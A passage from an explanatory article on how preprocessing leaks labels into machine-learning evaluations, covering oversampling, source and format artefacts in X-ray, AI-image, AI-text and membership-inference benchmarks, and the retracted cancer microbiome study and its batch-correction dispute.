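Roy's main figure, an inflation of 13 percentage points in F1, is the average of 26 points for SMOTE and practically zero for class weighting. Roy also found that 37% of the synthetic training cases had at least one parent in the test set. This is close to the 36% (1 − 0.8²) expected when a random 20% of cases go into the test set.

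Only some of the 26 points come from leaked copies. Using SMOTE before the split also balances the test set, which raises F1 even without leakage. A classifier that correctly identifies 78% of departing customers and 74% of the rest has an F1 of 0.62 on the real mix of customers and 0.76 on a balanced one. Balancing could therefore account for nearly all of the rise in logistic regression's F1, from 0.63 to 0.78. F1 rose by 23 to 30 points for the other classifiers, probably because they are better at recognizing near-copies.

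Even with the leak, the average accuracy was only 84%, so SMOTE before the split doesn't by itself explain the published 99%. The best-known study with that figure used a variant called SMOTE-ENN, which Roy did not try to reproduce. After adding synthetic cases, SMOTE-ENN deletes cases whose label differs from those of their nearest neighbours. If an analyst runs it on the whole table, it puts near-copies on both sides of the split and also removes many of the hardest cases from the test set.

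## What goes wrong when each class is prepared in a different way?

An analyst can keep copies of test rows out of the training set by splitting the data before oversampling. But a correct split doesn't prevent leakage if the positive and negative cases were prepared differently before they were combined into one table.

Suppose the hospital gets the records of its 60 ill patients from the heart ward and the records of its 140 healthy patients from local doctors. The ward's software writes a weight as "72.0" and the doctors' software writes "72". A classifier that reads the records as text can label all 200 patients correctly by looking for the decimal point, even if nothing else in the records is related to heart disease.

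Cross-validation would also give a perfect score, as would a separate test set from the same two places, because the ill patients in those data have decimal points too. The formatting is in effect a step T(x, y) that needs the label, like filling in cholesterol with the average for the patient's outcome group. A review of the analyst's code would find no fault, because she has estimated nothing from held-out data. But a new patient's record will come from one system whatever the diagnosis. If all the new records come from local doctors, the classifier will predict that everyone is well, and its AUC will fall from 1 to 0.5.

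Laboratory data can contain similar traces if staff process samples from sick and healthy patients in different batches. The examples below involve images and text, where a neural network can detect differences that people rarely notice.

### Chest X-rays from different collections

In early 2020, few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were publicly available. Many researchers took them from one online repository, where doctors around the world had uploaded images, and took X-rays of other people from older collections. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, describe a study that used 50 images of each class and reported 98% accuracy. Its healthy images came from a collection of children's X-rays, so the classifier may partly have been distinguishing adults from children.

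Maguolo and Nanni tested how much of this performance could come from recognizing the collection. They shrank each X-ray until its shorter side was 360 pixels, blacked out a central square of 300 pixels to hide most of the lungs, and trained a network to identify which of four collections each image came from. For every pair of collections, the AUC was between 0.93 and 0.999.

The best-known study of the problem is by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021). According to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, they trained networks on data like those in the published papers. The networks did well on held-out images from the same data but much worse on images from other hospitals. The networks relied on text markers, the patient's position and other details unrelated to the disease.

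Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, swapped the sources of the two classes. They had COVID-19 and other X-rays from a Spanish databank, and both kinds again from COVIDx, a dataset that other researchers had assembled from six repositories. They trained networks on COVID-19 images from one source and other images from the other, then reversed the sources in the test. Their published error rates imply these accuracies for one network, VGG19:

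| COVID-19 images in training | Other images in training | Accuracy, same sources | Accuracy, sources swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish databank | COVIDx | 98% | 22% |
| COVIDx | Spanish databank | 97% | 30% |

A network can score well below the 50% expected from guessing if it identifies an image's source and predicts the class that came from that source in training. When both classes in the training data came from the Spanish databank, VGG19 correctly classified 72% of new images from the databank and 60% of those from COVIDx.

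Dhont and colleagues had already resized all the images and evened out their contrast before training. When they also blacked out everything except the lungs, networks trained on COVIDx still did about as well on that dataset as before, so text markers and arrows can't be the whole explanation. Dhont and colleagues attribute the rest to overall differences in the pixels, such as contrast and noise.

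### Real photographs as JPEG, generated images as PNG

Classifiers that detect AI-generated images have had a similar problem with file formats. JPEG files save space by discarding fine detail, which leaves faint patterns in the picture, while PNG files keep every pixel exactly. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) found that the common datasets for this task stored generated images as PNGs and nearly all the real photographs as JPEGs.

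They studied GenImage, a large dataset of real photographs from ImageNet and images from eight generators. Most of the photographs were JPEGs saved at a quality of 96 out of 100. Their sizes varied, but were often around 450 pixels on each side. The generated images were square PNGs in four sizes, from 128 to 1,024 pixels wide.

When Grommelt and colleagues compressed the test images to JPEG at quality 95, a very mild compression, the detectors' average accuracy was only 54%, because they took most of the compressed fakes for real photographs. Compression might also have erased the marks that generators leave, so the researchers then compressed real portraits stored as PNG. One detector recognized 80% of the uncompressed portraits as real, 95% at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. Real photographs have no generator marks to erase, so the detector must have treated compression itself as a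 sign of a real image.

The detectors had also learned to use image size. Even after Grommelt and colleagues matched the formats, the detectors tended to make more mistakes on real photographs about as large as the generated images in their training data.

To remove both differences, Grommelt and colleagues kept only real photographs with a JPEG quality of 96 and sides of 450 to 550 pixels, and compressed 512-pixel generated images to the same quality. They also matched the two groups by subject. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, but average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one type of network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another. For the test, they converted every PNG to a JPEG of quality 96, which a user could do to any new image without knowing whether it was real.

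Removing the leak raised the average score because most of that average came from generators that the detector had not trained on, and the size shortcut failed when their images had a different size. The shortcut had helped when the size was the same. Without it, detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images lost about 7 percentage points on images from Wukong, a generator with the same output size.

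A format difference can also mislead researchers who test detectors that need no training. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), one detector's AUC on GenImage rose under heavy compression, as if compression made fakes easier to spot. The real photographs were already JPEGs, so compression at first affected them less than the fakes, which were PNGs. Correcting the format difference changed this trend but not the detectors' ranking.

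### What later image datasets did

The simplest fix is to compress the generated images in the same way as the real photographs. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) did this for a test set of 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images from GenImage, and also tested on a dataset that stores both kinds uncompressed.

Converting files to a common format at the end may not remove the traces of earlier compression. In the dataset behind *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), the real images were originally WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. The researchers converted the generated images to WebP and copied the real ones unchanged, which weakened the shortcut without removing it. Saving everything as JPEG could have created another shortcut, because the generated images still had the grid pattern from their first JPEG compression and would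 have gained a second grid aligned with it.

Newer datasets also try to match the content of real and generated images. *BIAS-ID* (2026) describes three methods: searching the web for real images that resemble the generated ones, generating images from descriptions of real ones, and passing real images through a generator that reconstructs them almost exactly. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Image Detection* (2026) uses shared captions for its 96,000 images. Shared captions make the subjects similar but don't match how the files are stored. Reconstruction can match content, size and format together, but *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) points out that reconstructions from one generator expose a detector only to that generator's artifacts.

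The real images have improved less. According to *Deepfakes* (2025), detection datasets still take them from the same few old collections, which contain only JPEGs, most of them small.

### Line breaks in human writing

Detectors of AI-written text can also learn from formatting. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten sets of scientific texts from public benchmarks. In three of them, the human texts were abstracts from the preprint site arXiv that kept the line breaks of their source files, usually after about 76 characters, while most of the AI text was in long unbroken lines.

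In a benchmark from a 2024 competition, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with 2% of the machine-written ones. The rule "a double space means a human wrote it" is therefore right 99% of the time. The organizers of a 2025 successor removed that difference but left one in line breaks, which appeared in 91% of human abstracts and 26% of machine-written ones.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained a logistic regression on 27 surface features, such as sentence length and the rate of line breaks, with no information about which words appeared. On the three sets of abstracts, its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) was 0.95 to 0.997, while the best of three standard detectors reached 0.87. After they put all the texts into the same format, the logistic regression's macro-F1 fell to between 0.73 and 0.75.

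This showed that the benchmarks contained a shortcut, but not that any detector used it. Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested this by giving machine-written abstracts the line breaks and spacing of human ones without changing a word. As a placebo, they reformatted the same abstracts in the style of other machine-written texts. Among the abstracts that one public detector had originally caught, the share whose verdict changed was 42 to 58 percentage points higher with human formatting than with the placebo. The detector had caught fewer than half of the abstracts, so these figures cover a selected group. Across all the machine-written abstracts, its score on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by 0.20 to 0.27 more than with the placebo. Another detector, RADAR, was hardly affected.

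In a different set of texts, only the machine-written ones had line breaks. In that set, the same edit raised the first detector's confidence that a text was machine-written, which is strong evidence that it was responding to the formatting.

In three other sets, the formatting was nearly the same for both classes, yet a classifier based on word counts separated them almost perfectly. Voznyuk and Grabovoy regard this as a real difference in style. When detectors' training data had the formatting shortcut, putting the texts into a common format before training raised macro-F1 on such clean data from 0.33 to 0.65.

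### Was this text in the training data?

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular text was in a language model's training data. Researchers use it to study privacy, copyright and whether test questions were in the training data. To evaluate a membership inference method, called an attack, they need texts known to be in the training data (members) and comparable texts known to be absent (non-members). Developers rarely set aside a random sample before training, so researchers usually collect the non-members afterwards, in a different way from the members.

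Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built "blind" classifiers that never query the language model. These look only at the texts, for example at dates, single words or short strings of characters. On all eight datasets that they tested, the blind classifiers beat the best published attack. The table shows five of them, with the share of members found when 1% of non-members raise a false alarm (5% for WikiMIA):

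| Dataset | Trace of how it was made | Best attack | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members from before 2017, non-members from 2023 on | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Old papers cite only old work | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | New topics | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI, image captions | Only non-members machine-translated | 2.5% | 8.9% |
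| Project Gutenberg books | Change in file headers | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The last three datasets were designed to avoid such differences. The Gutenberg members and non-members were books from the same publication years, 1850 to 1910. But Project Gutenberg had added the non-members to its website later, when its file headers had a slightly different format, including links that ended in ".html" instead of ".htm". In LAION-MI, stray Russian letters and non-breaking spaces were signs of membership, because the translation program that produced the non-members' captions rarely or never output them.

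The comparison is not entirely even. The blind classifiers were trained on labelled members and non-members, unlike most attacks, and Das and colleagues had to rebuild the private arXiv and Gutenberg datasets from their descriptions. If an attack does worse than a blind classifier, the benchmark can't show whether the attack uses any information from the model.

Removing duplicates from only one class also leaks the label. Suppose 10% of a collection is boilerplate that recurs many times, such as software licences. If researchers split the collection at random into members and non-members, then delete every non-member that also appears in the training data, boilerplate remains only among the members. Labelling all boilerplate "member" will then identify 10% of the members with no false alarms. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend removing duplicates from the whole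 collection before splitting it.

### Repaired membership benchmarks

Some newer benchmarks have repeated the old mistake. WikiMIA-24 uses later dates but the same collection method, so it probably has the same fault, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) acknowledges. *FiMMIA* (2025) tested several benchmarks with baselines that ignore the model and found severe differences in most of them.

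FiMMIA found LAION-MI mostly unaffected, which seems to contradict Das and colleagues. The results may differ because FiMMIA measured AUC, which rises little when only a small share of members is easy to identify. A classifier that identifies 8% of members with certainty and guesses about the rest has an AUC of 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.5 = 0.54, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

Wang and colleagues drew both members and non-members from a model's training texts. Developers shuffle these texts before training, and some publish the order along with copies of the model saved partway through. For such a copy, the texts it has already been trained on are members and the rest are non-members, so the two groups differ only by chance. On Pythia, a family of open models, the blind classifiers and the six published attacks all had AUCs of 0.49 to 0.51, and none of the attacks did significantly better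 than chance. Wang and colleagues note that a stronger attack has since succeeded elsewhere, but it requires training many extra models.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members to non-members with similar words and total length and, where the data allowed, similar dates and quality. A blind word-count classifier had an average AUC of 0.50, and the best attacks reached 0.68. The best attack that needed no labelled examples averaged 0.59 on ordinary pre-training text and 0.78 on the curated data that the developers added later, where mathematics problems were especially easy to detect. Deliberately mismatching the two groups shifted attacks' AUCs by as much as 0.42.

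The 0.68 is better evidence of real detection than the older results, but it may still be a little too high. Shi and colleagues rejected non-members that shared too many 13-word sequences with the training data, a filter they could not apply to members. Non-members may therefore have more unusual phrasing, which a classifier that counts single words can't detect.

### One route for every class

The best remedy is to collect every class from every source. DeGrave and Janizek suggest in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that each hospital contribute both positive and negative cases. If each class has its own source, no later adjustment can reliably separate the effects of class and source. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes this problem in probes, small classifiers trained on a language model's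 internal activations. The format of the questions was enough for a probe to separate supposed types of reasoning perfectly. Subtracting everything that the source dataset could explain removed nearly all the variation, possibly including any real signal.

For data that already exist, the analyst can work through these steps:

1. Write down how each class was collected, filtered, translated, converted and stored.
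2. Go back to the least processed version of every case, and run the same steps in the same order on all of them.
3. Apply every filter to all classes, and remove duplicates before splitting.
4. Match the classes on format, length, date and source, and discard cases that have no match.
5. Train a baseline on the traces of handling alone, test it on held-out cases, and report its score beside the classifier's.

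The baseline's inputs should contain as little of the real subject matter as possible. For X-rays it could use the borders of the image, for photographs the file format and dimensions, and for text the spacing, line breaks and dates. The hospital could use the number of decimal places, the order of the entries and the software that saved each record. If the main classifier has an AUC of 0.95 and this baseline has 0.94, the 0.95 is no evidence that anyone can predict heart disease. A baseline AUC of 0.50 is reassuring only about the traces the baseline was given. A check of publication years, for example, would have missed the problem in the Gutenberg dataset.

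## Can batch correction write the label into the data? The cancer microbiome dispute

When a study combines samples from several laboratories, the readings often differ for reasons unrelated to disease. One laboratory's machine may read high, or its staff may store samples for longer. Samples handled together form a batch, and batch correction adjusts the readings to remove differences between batches. This should prevent a classifier from identifying where a sample came from, but it can also add information about the label to the data.

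Batch correction can write the label into the data in two ways. The analyst may give the method the labels so that it preserves the difference between the classes. Or the batches may contain different mixes of classes, so anything that identifies a batch also indicates the class.

### Preserving a difference that doesn't exist

The simplest correction subtracts each batch's average from its readings. If one batch has a larger share of ill patients than another, part of the difference between the averages may come from the disease, and the correction removes that too. Many methods therefore let the analyst specify a difference to preserve. They estimate the effects of batch and disease together, then subtract only the batch effect.

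Suppose batch 1 has nine ill patients and one well patient, and batch 2 has one ill patient and nine well ones. A blood protein is unrelated to the disease, and both laboratories measure it correctly. Its readings average 50 among the nine ill patients in batch 1 and also among the nine well patients in batch 2. By chance, the one well patient in batch 1 has a reading of 60, and the one ill patient in batch 2 has a reading of 40.

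| | Ill, before | Well, before | Ill, after | Well, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 (nine ill, one well) | 50 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Batch 2 (one ill, nine well) | 40 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Average over both batches | 49 | 51 | 40 | 50 |

Within each batch, ill patients' readings are 10 lower than well patients', so the method estimates that the disease lowers readings by 10. If so, batch 1's readings must be 10 too high, and the method subtracts 10 from each of them. Two chance readings therefore widen the gap between ill and well patients from 2 to 10.

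Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2016) warned about this in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences may lead to exaggerated confidence in downstream analyses*. The danger is in treating the corrected table as if it had never had batches. With the two batches above, the correction makes the gaps in noise features about 1.7 times as large as usual, and nearly a quarter of these features would pass a significance test that only 5% should pass.

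Cross-validation doesn't expose the problem if the analyst corrects the whole table first, because the held-out patients' labels have already influenced the correction. Suppose she has 100 such noise features and adds them into one score, weighting each by its gap among the training patients. Leave-one-out cross-validation would give an accuracy of about 98%. If each batch had five ill and five well patients, cross-validation would give about 50%, which is correct for noise.

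Tonkin-Hill (2023) showed the same effect in *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses*. The simulation had 200 samples from four batches, up to 500 microbial species, and two made-up diseases that had no effect on the species. When the diseases were spread evenly across the batches, the correction added no obvious signal. When Tonkin-Hill instead gave one disease to about five sixths of the samples in two batches and to none in the other two, the samples clustered by disease after correction.

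### Marking the class without using the label

Batch correction can write the labels into the data even if the method never receives them. Suppose laboratory A handles only adrenal cancers and laboratory B handles every other kind. Laboratory A's readings are 3 units lower on average across all microbes, so the analyst adds 3 to every reading from A. A virus that is absent from every sample, and so had a reading of 0 throughout, now has a reading of 3 in every adrenal cancer sample and 0 in all the others.

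This is the same fault as preparing each class differently, so a correct split does not expose it. Here, though, the analyst introduced the mark while trying to remove one.

### Microbes in 33 kinds of cancer

Both routes were possible in one of the best-known studies of microbes and cancer. *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore, Kopylova, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) searched for microbes in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of genetic data from tumours. Laboratories had produced the data to study human genes, but sequencing also picks up DNA or RNA fragments from any bacteria and viruses in a sample.

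Poore and colleagues took the fragments, called reads, that had not matched the human genome. They used the program Kraken to compare these reads with a database of microbial genomes, and counted the reads for each of 1,993 genera. After quality checks, they had 17,625 samples covering 33 kinds of cancer.

They then normalised the counts in two steps. The first, called voom, converted each count to a logarithm relative to the sample's total. The second, supervised normalisation (SNM), removed differences associated with five technical variables:

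- which of eight centres sequenced the sample
- which of six types of machine the centre used
- whether it sequenced DNA or RNA
- which of 191 hospitals or other sites supplied the tissue
- whether the supplier had preserved it in formalin and paraffin.

The analysts also set both steps to preserve differences in "sample type", which distinguishes tumours from normal tissue and blood. They could not do the same for cancer type because some cancers came from only one centre, so the method could not separate the effect of the cancer from that of the centre.

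The normalisation used as input the same label that the classifiers separating tumours from normal tissue had to predict. It did not use cancer type, which the other classifiers had to predict, but the centres and hospitals supplied different mixes of cancers. Poore and colleagues normalised the table before splitting it into 70% for training and 30% for testing.

According to a later critique, most of the classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate. Some could identify a cancer from microbial DNA in the patient's blood, which suggested a new kind of diagnostic test. Members of the team started a company, Micronoma, to develop the idea.

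Poore and colleagues checked whether their method would generalize. They divided the raw data into two halves, normalised each half separately, and tested each half's classifiers on the other. Performance was very similar. This is good evidence against the pure form of the first route, since chance readings would produce different false gaps in each half. It is much weaker evidence against the second, because they had balanced the halves by centre, sample type and cancer, so a systematic mark for a centre would probably appear in both.

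### Human reads counted as bacteria

In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) began with doubts about the microbes that the classifiers relied on, many of which live only in places such as the ocean or extreme environments. They reported two separate errors.

The first problem was in the raw counts. Programs that match reads to the human genome miss some human reads, so many of the supposedly non-human reads were human. Some bacterial genomes in Kraken's database contained human DNA by mistake, and the database did not include the human genome as an alternative match, so Kraken assigned human reads to bacteria.

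Gihawi and colleagues recounted the reads in 156 bladder samples using only finished bacterial genomes, with the human genome included:

| Genus | Original reads per sample | Recounted reads per sample |
|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

Of the bladder counts that were originally at least 10, 98.5% were at least ten times too high. The researchers also reproduced the error in one tumour sample. A database of only *Streptococcus* genomes matched 1.4 million read pairs, 98% of which were human. When they added the human genome to the database, the number fell to 10,792.

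These false counts don't leak the label by themselves, since every sample contains human DNA. They could still help a classifier recognize a batch, because the Atlas used different versions of the human genome at different times, and each version leaves a different set of human reads behind.

### A shrimp virus that identified a human cancer

The second error concerned the normalised values. The shrimp virus *Hepandensovirus* had a raw count of zero in all but one of the 17,625 samples. That sample had two reads and was not an adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland. Yet after normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenocortical carcinoma samples had the same value, 3.078874655. Only 77 other samples had a value that low or lower.

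A classifier could therefore find 90% of these cancers with a single cut-off and wrongly flag only 0.4% of the other samples. In the most strictly filtered version of the data, this virus was the classifier's most important feature for recognizing the cancer.

*Mulikevirus* gave a similar result in head and neck cancer. None of the 906 samples had any reads from it, but after normalisation nearly all the tumours had higher values than the normal tissue. Of the 70 normal samples, 38 shared one exact value, 18 shared another and five shared a third.

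To test how much a classifier could learn from such marks, Gihawi and colleagues selected 16,567 samples and 170 rare genera for which every raw count was zero. They replaced the zeros with the normalised values, which were available for 66 of the genera, and kept the 12,803 samples from primary tumours. Then they used Poore and colleagues' code to train a classifier for each of 32 cancers.

Median sensitivity was 0.94 and median specificity 0.90. For 14 of the 32 cancers, the AUC was at least as high as in the original study. Gihawi and colleagues concluded that the normalisation had added information about the tumour type to the data, although they did not know exactly where it had gone wrong.

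### The reply from the original team

Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, defended the 2020 findings by pointing out that the normalisation had never received the cancer type. This is correct, but it doesn't cover the comparisons of tumours with normal tissue, because the normalisation did receive the sample type, which distinguishes the two.

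They also compared raw and normalised data within single sequencing centres. By their account, centre, machine and the choice of DNA or RNA together explained about 96% of the variation in the raw counts, so analysing one centre at a time removed most of the technical differences. In seven single-centre subsets, classifiers trained on raw and normalised data had equivalent AUCs, both for telling cancers apart and for separating tumours from normal tissue. The two sets also tended to rely on the same genera.

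This is the strongest evidence in the reply, because it shows that the classifiers could perform well without batch correction. But it cannot rule out that the correction left a mark that separates one centre from another. All samples from a centre receive the same adjustment for that centre, so the adjustment can't help a classifier tell cancers apart within the centre. Equal performance also doesn't mean that the classifiers used all the same information. A genus with no reads is useless to a classifier trained on raw counts, but the normalised *Hepandensovirus* values were very useful.

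A classifier that works on raw data may also be recognizing contamination rather than microbes in the tumour, because hospitals differ in both the cancers they treat and the contamination they introduce, even among samples sequenced at the same centre. Sepich-Poore and colleagues conceded that centres and hospitals had uneven mixes of cancers, and that correcting for centre and hospital could in theory have indirectly introduced information about cancer type into the data. They considered the effect unimportant in practice because classifiers had performed similarly on the raw and normalised data.

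On the first error, they found human sequences in only 583 of the database's 59,963 genomes, about 1%. This low percentage is not very reassuring, because a few contaminated genomes can still attract many human reads. Their better evidence is that removing all 145 affected genera left the classifiers' performance about the same. They also repeated the analysis with stricter removal of human reads and again found differences between cancers, including in uncorrected data from single centres.

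### What the shuffled labels could show

Sepich-Poore and colleagues also shuffled the labels as a control, and performance fell as expected. This tests the normalisation only if they shuffled the labels before normalising. They state that they did not recompute the original normalised table, so for that table they must have shuffled the labels afterwards. They also normalised a smaller table of 184 genera afresh, but they do not state in their methods section whether they shuffled its labels before or after normalising.

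Shuffling the labels after normalisation can't show whether the normalisation leaked. Suppose normalisation gives the absent virus a value of 3 in every adrenal cancer sample and 0 in all others. If the analyst then shuffles the cancer labels, the 3s no longer match them and the classifier's performance drops to chance. The same would happen if the 3s were a real biological difference. The control shows only that the training and testing code does not produce high scores by itself.

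Shuffling the labels and then rerunning the normalisation would test the first route. If the normalisation writes the labels it is set to preserve into the data, it will do the same with the shuffled labels, and the classifier will predict them better than chance. This test would miss the second route, because shuffling labels across the whole table also breaks the link between centre and cancer.

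### How an empty feature can become informative without leakage

Austin and Korem, who helped write that reply, later challenged the inference from empty genera. In *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features* (2025), they showed that a genus with no reads can become predictive even if the analyst transforms each sample separately and uses no labels.

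They used the centred log-ratio, a common transformation for microbial data. It divides each microbe's share of a sample by the geometric mean of all the shares in that sample, then takes the logarithm. Zero has no logarithm, so analysts first add a tiny number such as 0.000001 to every share.

In a simulated dataset, the geometric mean was typically 0.018 in positive samples and 0.0009 in negative ones. A microbe that was absent from every sample therefore got these values:

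positive: ln(0.000001/0.018) = −9.8

negative: ln(0.000001/0.0009) = −6.8

The two groups separate perfectly on a microbe that no sample contains, because its normalised value reflects the other microbes in the sample. Austin and Korem objected to calling the all-zero classifiers information-free because normalised values can legitimately carry this information.

They applied the same transformation to four genera that Gihawi and colleagues had highlighted. Three of them, including *Hepandensovirus*, became associated with the cancer in question, although one of the three, *Nitrospira* in lung cancer, already differed in the raw data. The exception, *Mulikevirus*, was compared between tumours and normal tissue. The normalisation had received that label, so the first route could operate in this case.

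Their argument shows that an informative empty feature does not by itself prove leakage, but it explains the actual values less well. An association can be statistically significant in thousands of samples and still be far too weak to pick out 90% of one cancer's samples. A transformation that depends on each sample's own contents would normally give 71 samples 71 slightly different values. Exact ties suggest that the samples shared an adjustment, though samples with almost no reads left after filtering might also be tied.

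Austin and Korem acknowledged that they "did not demonstrate that such leakage did not exist" and that they had not validated the original normalisation.

In *Reply to Austin and Korem*, Salzberg (2025), who was corresponding author on the 2023 critique, called their argument a straw man. He said the critique had never declared the study invalid merely because sparse features became associated with cancer. He did not object to their theoretical points and stood by all the critique's original findings. But the critique had also concluded that the signals in the all-zero classifiers must be artefacts of the normalisation, and Austin and Korem's counterexample weakens that inference.

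### The retraction and later work

*Nature* retracted the 2020 paper on June 26, 2024, after it had been cited 610 times. According to the notice, reproduced by Retraction Watch, expert reviewers confirmed that some findings were affected and that "the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction. The notice does not mention leakage or say which error was decisive, so it doesn't settle the dispute about the normalisation. Rob Knight, who led the study, said that the retraction was warranted but the major conclusions were true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* in Becker's Hospital Review.

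Other researchers had used the same data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin retracted a 2022 study that predicted cancer survival and drug response, because they could not reproduce their results with an updated method. In 2024, the journal *iMeta* issued an expression of concern about a study of microbes in adrenocortical carcinoma, and the researchers agreed to re-analyse their data.

A later sequencing study at Johns Hopkins found far less microbial DNA than earlier work had reported in the same tissue samples, and no link between microbes and many cancers, according to ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome*. Some known links remained. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* that human papillomavirus was still the most abundant microbe in cervical cancer after stricter processing.

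Zhu and colleagues attribute the false signals to the correction for sequencing centre, since ten cancers, including adrenocortical carcinoma, came only from the University of North Carolina. This can't be the whole explanation for *Hepandensovirus*. Adjusting for that centre alone would have given the other nine cancers the same low value, but few other samples had a value that low. Hospital or another technical variable would have to be involved as well.

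Tonkin-Hill tried a much stricter correction on 1,809 tumour samples from 16 cancers, using normal tissue as a control for contamination and then removing differences between hospitals. The classifier's accuracy was 6.1%, about what random guessing would give. This doesn't prove the original signal was false, because normal tissue near a tumour may contain the same microbes, and removing hospital differences also removes any real differences between cancers that came from different hospitals.

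### An experiment that would test the normalisation

It is well established that the raw counts were inflated and that genera with no reads have values in the normalised table that identify cancers. The source of those values is still uncertain. They could come from the preserved sample type, the corrections for centre and hospital, the other microbes in each sample, or a mistake in running the code.

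An experiment could separate most of these explanations:

1. Keep each sample's cancer type, sample type, centre and hospital unchanged, but randomly swap the complete sets of raw microbial counts among samples that the same centre sequenced by the same method.
2. Run the original normalisation code on the swapped table.
3. Train and test the same classifiers within each centre, once on the swapped raw counts and once on the normalised values.
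4. Repeat with many random swaps, and again without telling the normalisation to preserve sample type.

Within a centre, the swapped counts are unrelated to the cancer, so classifiers trained on them should perform at chance. If classifiers trained on the normalised values do better, the normalisation must have added the information. If that advantage disappears when sample type is left out, the first route is responsible. If the classifiers were relying on each sample's own microbes, they would perform at chance in every case, because those microbes moved with the swapped counts.

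A result at chance would be less conclusive, because the swaps also remove real differences between hospitals, which the normalisation might have turned into marks. Comparing raw and normalised performance across centres would help show whether correcting for centre had added anything.

None of this would establish whether tumours have distinctive microbes. Researchers would need to collect new samples and have every centre process every type of cancer, tissue from people without cancer, and blank samples to measure contamination.

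## How common is the problem, and how much does each mistake inflate results?

Most of the studies described so far attracted attention because their results looked badly wrong, so they can't show how often researchers make these mistakes or how much a typical one inflates results. Surveys of published papers give some idea of how common the mistakes are. To measure the inflation, several researchers have made the mistakes on purpose on many datasets and compared the scores with those from a correct analysis.

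### Counting affected papers

Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers with leakage across 17 fields. They drew these from 22 earlier reviews, in which specialists had reported errors in their own fields. Their survey is ongoing, and according to Roth it had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024.

These counts include only errors that somebody found, so they don't measure the share of papers affected. A field appears in the survey only if someone has published a review that found leakage there, and the total grows as more people look. Kapoor and Narayanan call their figure a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code or data. Someone who only read the papers would probably have missed the imputation error in the civil-war forecasts. However, the total covers eight kinds of leakage, and some of them, such as training on data from after the test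 period, have nothing to do with preprocessing.

A few narrower reviews report how many papers they examined, so we can calculate a rate from them. The first three rows of the table come from reviews described earlier. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) cite the fourth in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*. For the last row, Moscovich and Rosset read every article they could find that was published in *Science* over a year and a half and used cross-validation to test a predictive model.

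| Papers reviewed | Mistake | Affected |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer gene-expression classifiers, 2004 | Biased estimate of accuracy | 12 of 28 (43%) |
| Predictions of premature birth | Suspected oversampling before the split | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Radiomics with unequal classes, 2023 | Probable resampling before the split | 5 of 34 (15%) |
| Predictions from brain scans | Possible reduction of features using all the data | 10 of 57 (18%) |
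| Articles in *Science* | Label-blind preprocessing of all the data | 7 of 20 (35%) |

Averaging these percentages would make no sense because the mistakes differ so much in severity. The preprocessing in the seven *Science* articles consisted of standardizing features, dropping rare categories, setting cut-offs at percentiles or running PCA. None of these steps used the labels, and most of them probably did little harm. The samples are also small. With 7 out of 20, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 57%. Still, the table suggests that the problem is not rare.

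Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that leakage persists in science partly because scientists usually have the whole dataset from the start, whereas the organizers of a prediction contest withhold the test labels. Software documentation has sometimes encouraged the mistake too. Moscovich and Rosset note that the user guide for LIBSVM, a popular package for support vector machines, recommended scaling all the data before cross-validation.

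Contests can therefore serve as a check on published results, though the comparison needs care. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* describes a blind contest to identify autism from brain scans. The best entries had an AUC of about 0.80 on the hidden data and 0.72 on data from another site, while some published studies report accuracies of 95% to 100%. The benchmark paper attributes the gap to evaluation. But those studies used questionnaires as well as scans, and the answers may partly restate the diagnosis, since doctors diagnose autism by observing behaviour. The reported AUCs of recent models are 0.70 to 0.80, similar to those of the contest entries.

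### Agents that choose their own validation

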